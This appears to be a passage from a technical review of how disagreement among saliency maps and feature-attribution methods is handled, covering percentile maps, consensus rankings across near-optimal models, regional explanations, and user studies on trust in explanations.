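On images of lung tissue, higher percentiles located cancer cells better. The AUC rose from 0.596 at the 1st percentile to 0.720 at the 99th, compared with 0.664 for the average. Bykov and colleagues suggest using high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is a serious error, and low ones to direct a pathologist to the most certain areas. They compared the maps with pathologists' annotations but didn't test whether the maps helped pathologists.

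Percentiles also treat each pixel separately. If half the networks rely only on an animal's head and the other half only on its tail, the percentile maps are the same as if half relied on both and the other half on neither. To reveal these differences, Bykov and colleagues group similar maps of the same image and show each group's average and size. They found seven groups for one picture of trousers.

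### Keeping only the rankings that all good models share

A stricter approach is to report only what every well-performing model supports. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, consider all models of a given type whose error is at most a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. They drop any feature whose score is positive in some of these models and negative in others. For the remaining features, they rank $i$ no higher than $j$ only if

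$$|\phi_i(h)| \le |\phi_j(h)| \quad\text{for every model } h \text{ with error at most } \epsilon$$

where $\phi_i(h)$ is the score of feature $i$ in model $h$. Features on which the models split remain unranked relative to each other.

Suppose three models score features $a$, $b$ and $c$ as (5, 3, 1), (4, 1, 3) and (6, 2, 2.5). All three put $a$ first, but one ranks $b$ above $c$ and two do the reverse. The mean scores are 5, 2 and 2.17, so averaging ranks $c$ slightly above $b$ and hides the disagreement. The consensus places $a$ above both and leaves $b$ and $c$ unranked relative to each other.

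The result depends on the tolerance. Give the three models the error rates below, and add a fourth model that is slightly worse.

| Model's scores for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Error | Consensus if the tolerance equals this error |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 3) | 10.0% | $a$, then $c$, then $b$ |
| (6, 2, 2.5) | 10.2% | $a$, then $c$, then $b$ |
| (5, 3, 1) | 10.5% | $a$ above $b$ and $c$ |
| (2, 3, 1) | 11.0% | $a$ above $c$ only |

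A wider tolerance can only remove statements. For linear and additive models, Laberge and colleagues can calculate the full range of each score without training every model:

$$\phi_i(\hat h) \pm c_i\sqrt{\epsilon - \hat L}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the best-fitting model, $\hat L$ is its error, and $c_i$ depends on the data and the input. The square root makes the range widen quickly at first. An extra error of 0.01 gives half the range that 0.04 gives, so even a small tolerance can overturn conclusions from the best model.

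They demonstrate this by comparing two defendants from the COMPAS data, a 22-year-old Black man with a risk score of 6 and a 54-year-old white man with a score of 3. In the best-fitting model, race helped explain the higher score. Race had the opposite effect in some models whose loss was no more than 2% above the minimum, but age was the most important feature in every model within that limit. This doesn't show how the COMPAS tool itself treats race, because the models only imitate it, and they use seven features instead of its 137.

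An artificial example gives some evidence that withholding a ranking can be right. Laberge and colleagues trained five networks on a function in which two features were equally important at the chosen input. In the averaged map, the features scored 4.65 and 3.90. One network reversed their order, and it had the second-lowest error of the five, so the consensus left the two features unranked.

Laberge and colleagues prove that any ranking shared by all the models also holds in their average. The consensus therefore never contradicts the averaged map and only omits the rankings on which the models disagree. The rankings it keeps hold for every model in the set, including the one in use if it belongs to the set. In the earlier loan example, where the averaged map fitted neither model, the consensus would leave the two features unranked.

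Keeping only the statements on which all models agree leaves the ranking incomplete. On census data used to predict income, Laberge and colleagues accepted random forests with an error of up to 17%, about 3 percentage points above the best. They could keep only 54% of the statements that a single known model would allow. One model can rule out a statement that holds for 999 others.

Their main reason for requiring unanimity is that majorities can be inconsistent. If three models rank the features $a, b, c$; $b, c, a$; and $c, a, b$, then two of the three put $a$ above $b$, two put $b$ above $c$, and two put $c$ above $a$. Unanimous rankings can't form such a cycle. They also argue that a single model that disagrees with the rest is still a good model by the chosen standard, so its ranking counts.

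Their exact calculations don't cover neural networks. One could retrain a network several times and keep the rankings that all the copies share, but a few copies may miss part of the range. Comparing individual pixels would be impractical because a 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs. The 256 patches that Xu and colleagues used would give 32,640 pairs, which are easy to calculate but still need a good visual display.

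### Splitting the data until the methods agree

When explanation methods disagree about a model, it may help to explain the model separately on different parts of the data. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) studies three methods that differ in how they treat interactions, meaning effects that depend on several features together. Partial dependence leaves interactions out, SHAP divides them equally between the features involved, and permutation importance gives each of those features the full effect.

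Suppose a model computes $a + b + 2ab + 1.5c$, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. When $a = b = c = 1$, the interaction term $2ab$ contributes 2.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| SHAP | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Permutation importance | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

On the data where $b = 1$, the model reduces to $3a + 1 + 1.5c$, and all three methods score $a$ at 3. Where $b = -1$, it reduces to $-a - 1 + 1.5c$, so raising $a$ lowers the output. Partial dependence over all the data gave an effect of 1, the average of 3 and −1, which is wrong for both halves. In this case, the disagreement was a useful sign of an interaction that any single map would have hidden.

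Laberge and colleagues find the splits with a decision tree. On bicycle rental data, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every tree for that dataset split on working day first, and the resulting regions had different daily patterns of demand. Across six datasets, the trees reduced disagreement more than random splits or ordinary decision trees did, although ordinary decision trees shrank the scores themselves the most. However, readers have to understand the regions and read a separate explanation for each, and the deepest trees have up to eight regions.

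Those trees address only interactions. *GRANITE* (2026) extends the approach to disagreements caused by dependence between features. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a more general argument for finding simple regions. It concludes that common explanations reveal little about a model unless one can assume that the model is fairly simple or robust.

Grouping pixels may be more natural for images than splitting the data. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that if no interactions remain between groups, a single explanation is optimal on all the faithfulness measures they consider. This is the strongest theoretical case for a single map. In the example above, treating $a$ and $b$ as one group gives it a score of 4 under every method, but the map no longer separates $a$ from $b$. Groups that are too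 large tell the reader little, and in the extreme case all methods agree because the whole image is one group.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model itself by adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective. According to Laberge and colleagues, this tends to make the model more linear, which fits their finding that interactions cause disagreement. The approach does not help explain a model that is already in use.

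### Whether disagreement signals an error

Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that 76.8% of pairs of models with the same prediction differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% shared none. Disagreement this common can't by itself be a useful sign that a prediction is wrong, because it would also flag many correct predictions.

Agreement can also come from a shared error, including among retrained models. Bykov and colleagues examined a network that had learned to recognise horses partly from a watermark on the photographs. The watermark was prominent even in the 5th-percentile map, so nearly all the sampled networks relied on it. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), on detecting poultry disease from sound, notes that any persistent background artefact can produce high agreement across models and methods. Different methods can also share a weakness.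 *Regional Explanations*, by Amoukou and Brunel, shows that Shapley values and LIME can both misjudge which features matter locally, even when computed exactly.

Agreement between models' *predictions* is a better sign. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested ensembles that predict only when all members agree, and found them more accurate and more stable than single models, but it warns against treating agreement as proof of correctness.

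*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether plausible saliency maps accompany correct findings on chest X-rays. On one of its datasets, the plausibility score separated correct from incorrect findings no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.487 and 0.536 for two models. The prediction margin, which needs no map, was the best single score in five of six combinations of model and hospital data, with AUCs of 0.646 to 0.685. The study did not measure disagreement between maps, but the prediction margin would be a sensible baseline for any test of it, and a disagreement score would need to identify errors that the margin misses.

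### How readers respond to more information

Readers who are shown conflicting maps may take the extra material as a sign of quality instead of treating the conflict as a reason for caution. In the user study *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants who saw the most explanatory material gave a discriminatory model an average trust rating of 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. The group that saw the most was also more likely to call the model fair. The material didn't consist of conflicting maps, so a clear contradiction might have had a different effect.

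*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposes prompting doubt more directly, by showing the explanation of a second model that makes the opposite prediction. The reader then sees an argument for each answer. This works only when the models' predictions differ.

*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that when explanations conflict, a dishonest developer could choose whichever one makes an unfair decision look acceptable. A company that averages its maps can do something similar by choosing which base maps to include and how to normalise them. Fixing the methods in advance and publishing every map would make this harder.

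A single map is quicker to read, and some tasks need one. A radiologist with time to re-examine only one region needs to know which to choose, and an incomplete ranking may not identify one. The reader's expertise also matters. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, found only one that examined expertise in the subject. In that study, more expert radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones, while less expert radiologists did better with ordinary heatmaps than with a more elaborate colour scheme.

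A compromise is to show the averaged map and mark the patches whose sign or rank differs between models. The averaged map would still rank every patch, and the unmarked rankings would hold in every model in the set. The display would need testing with its intended readers, because *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that the type of visualisation and the range of values displayed both affect how people interpret uncertain maps.
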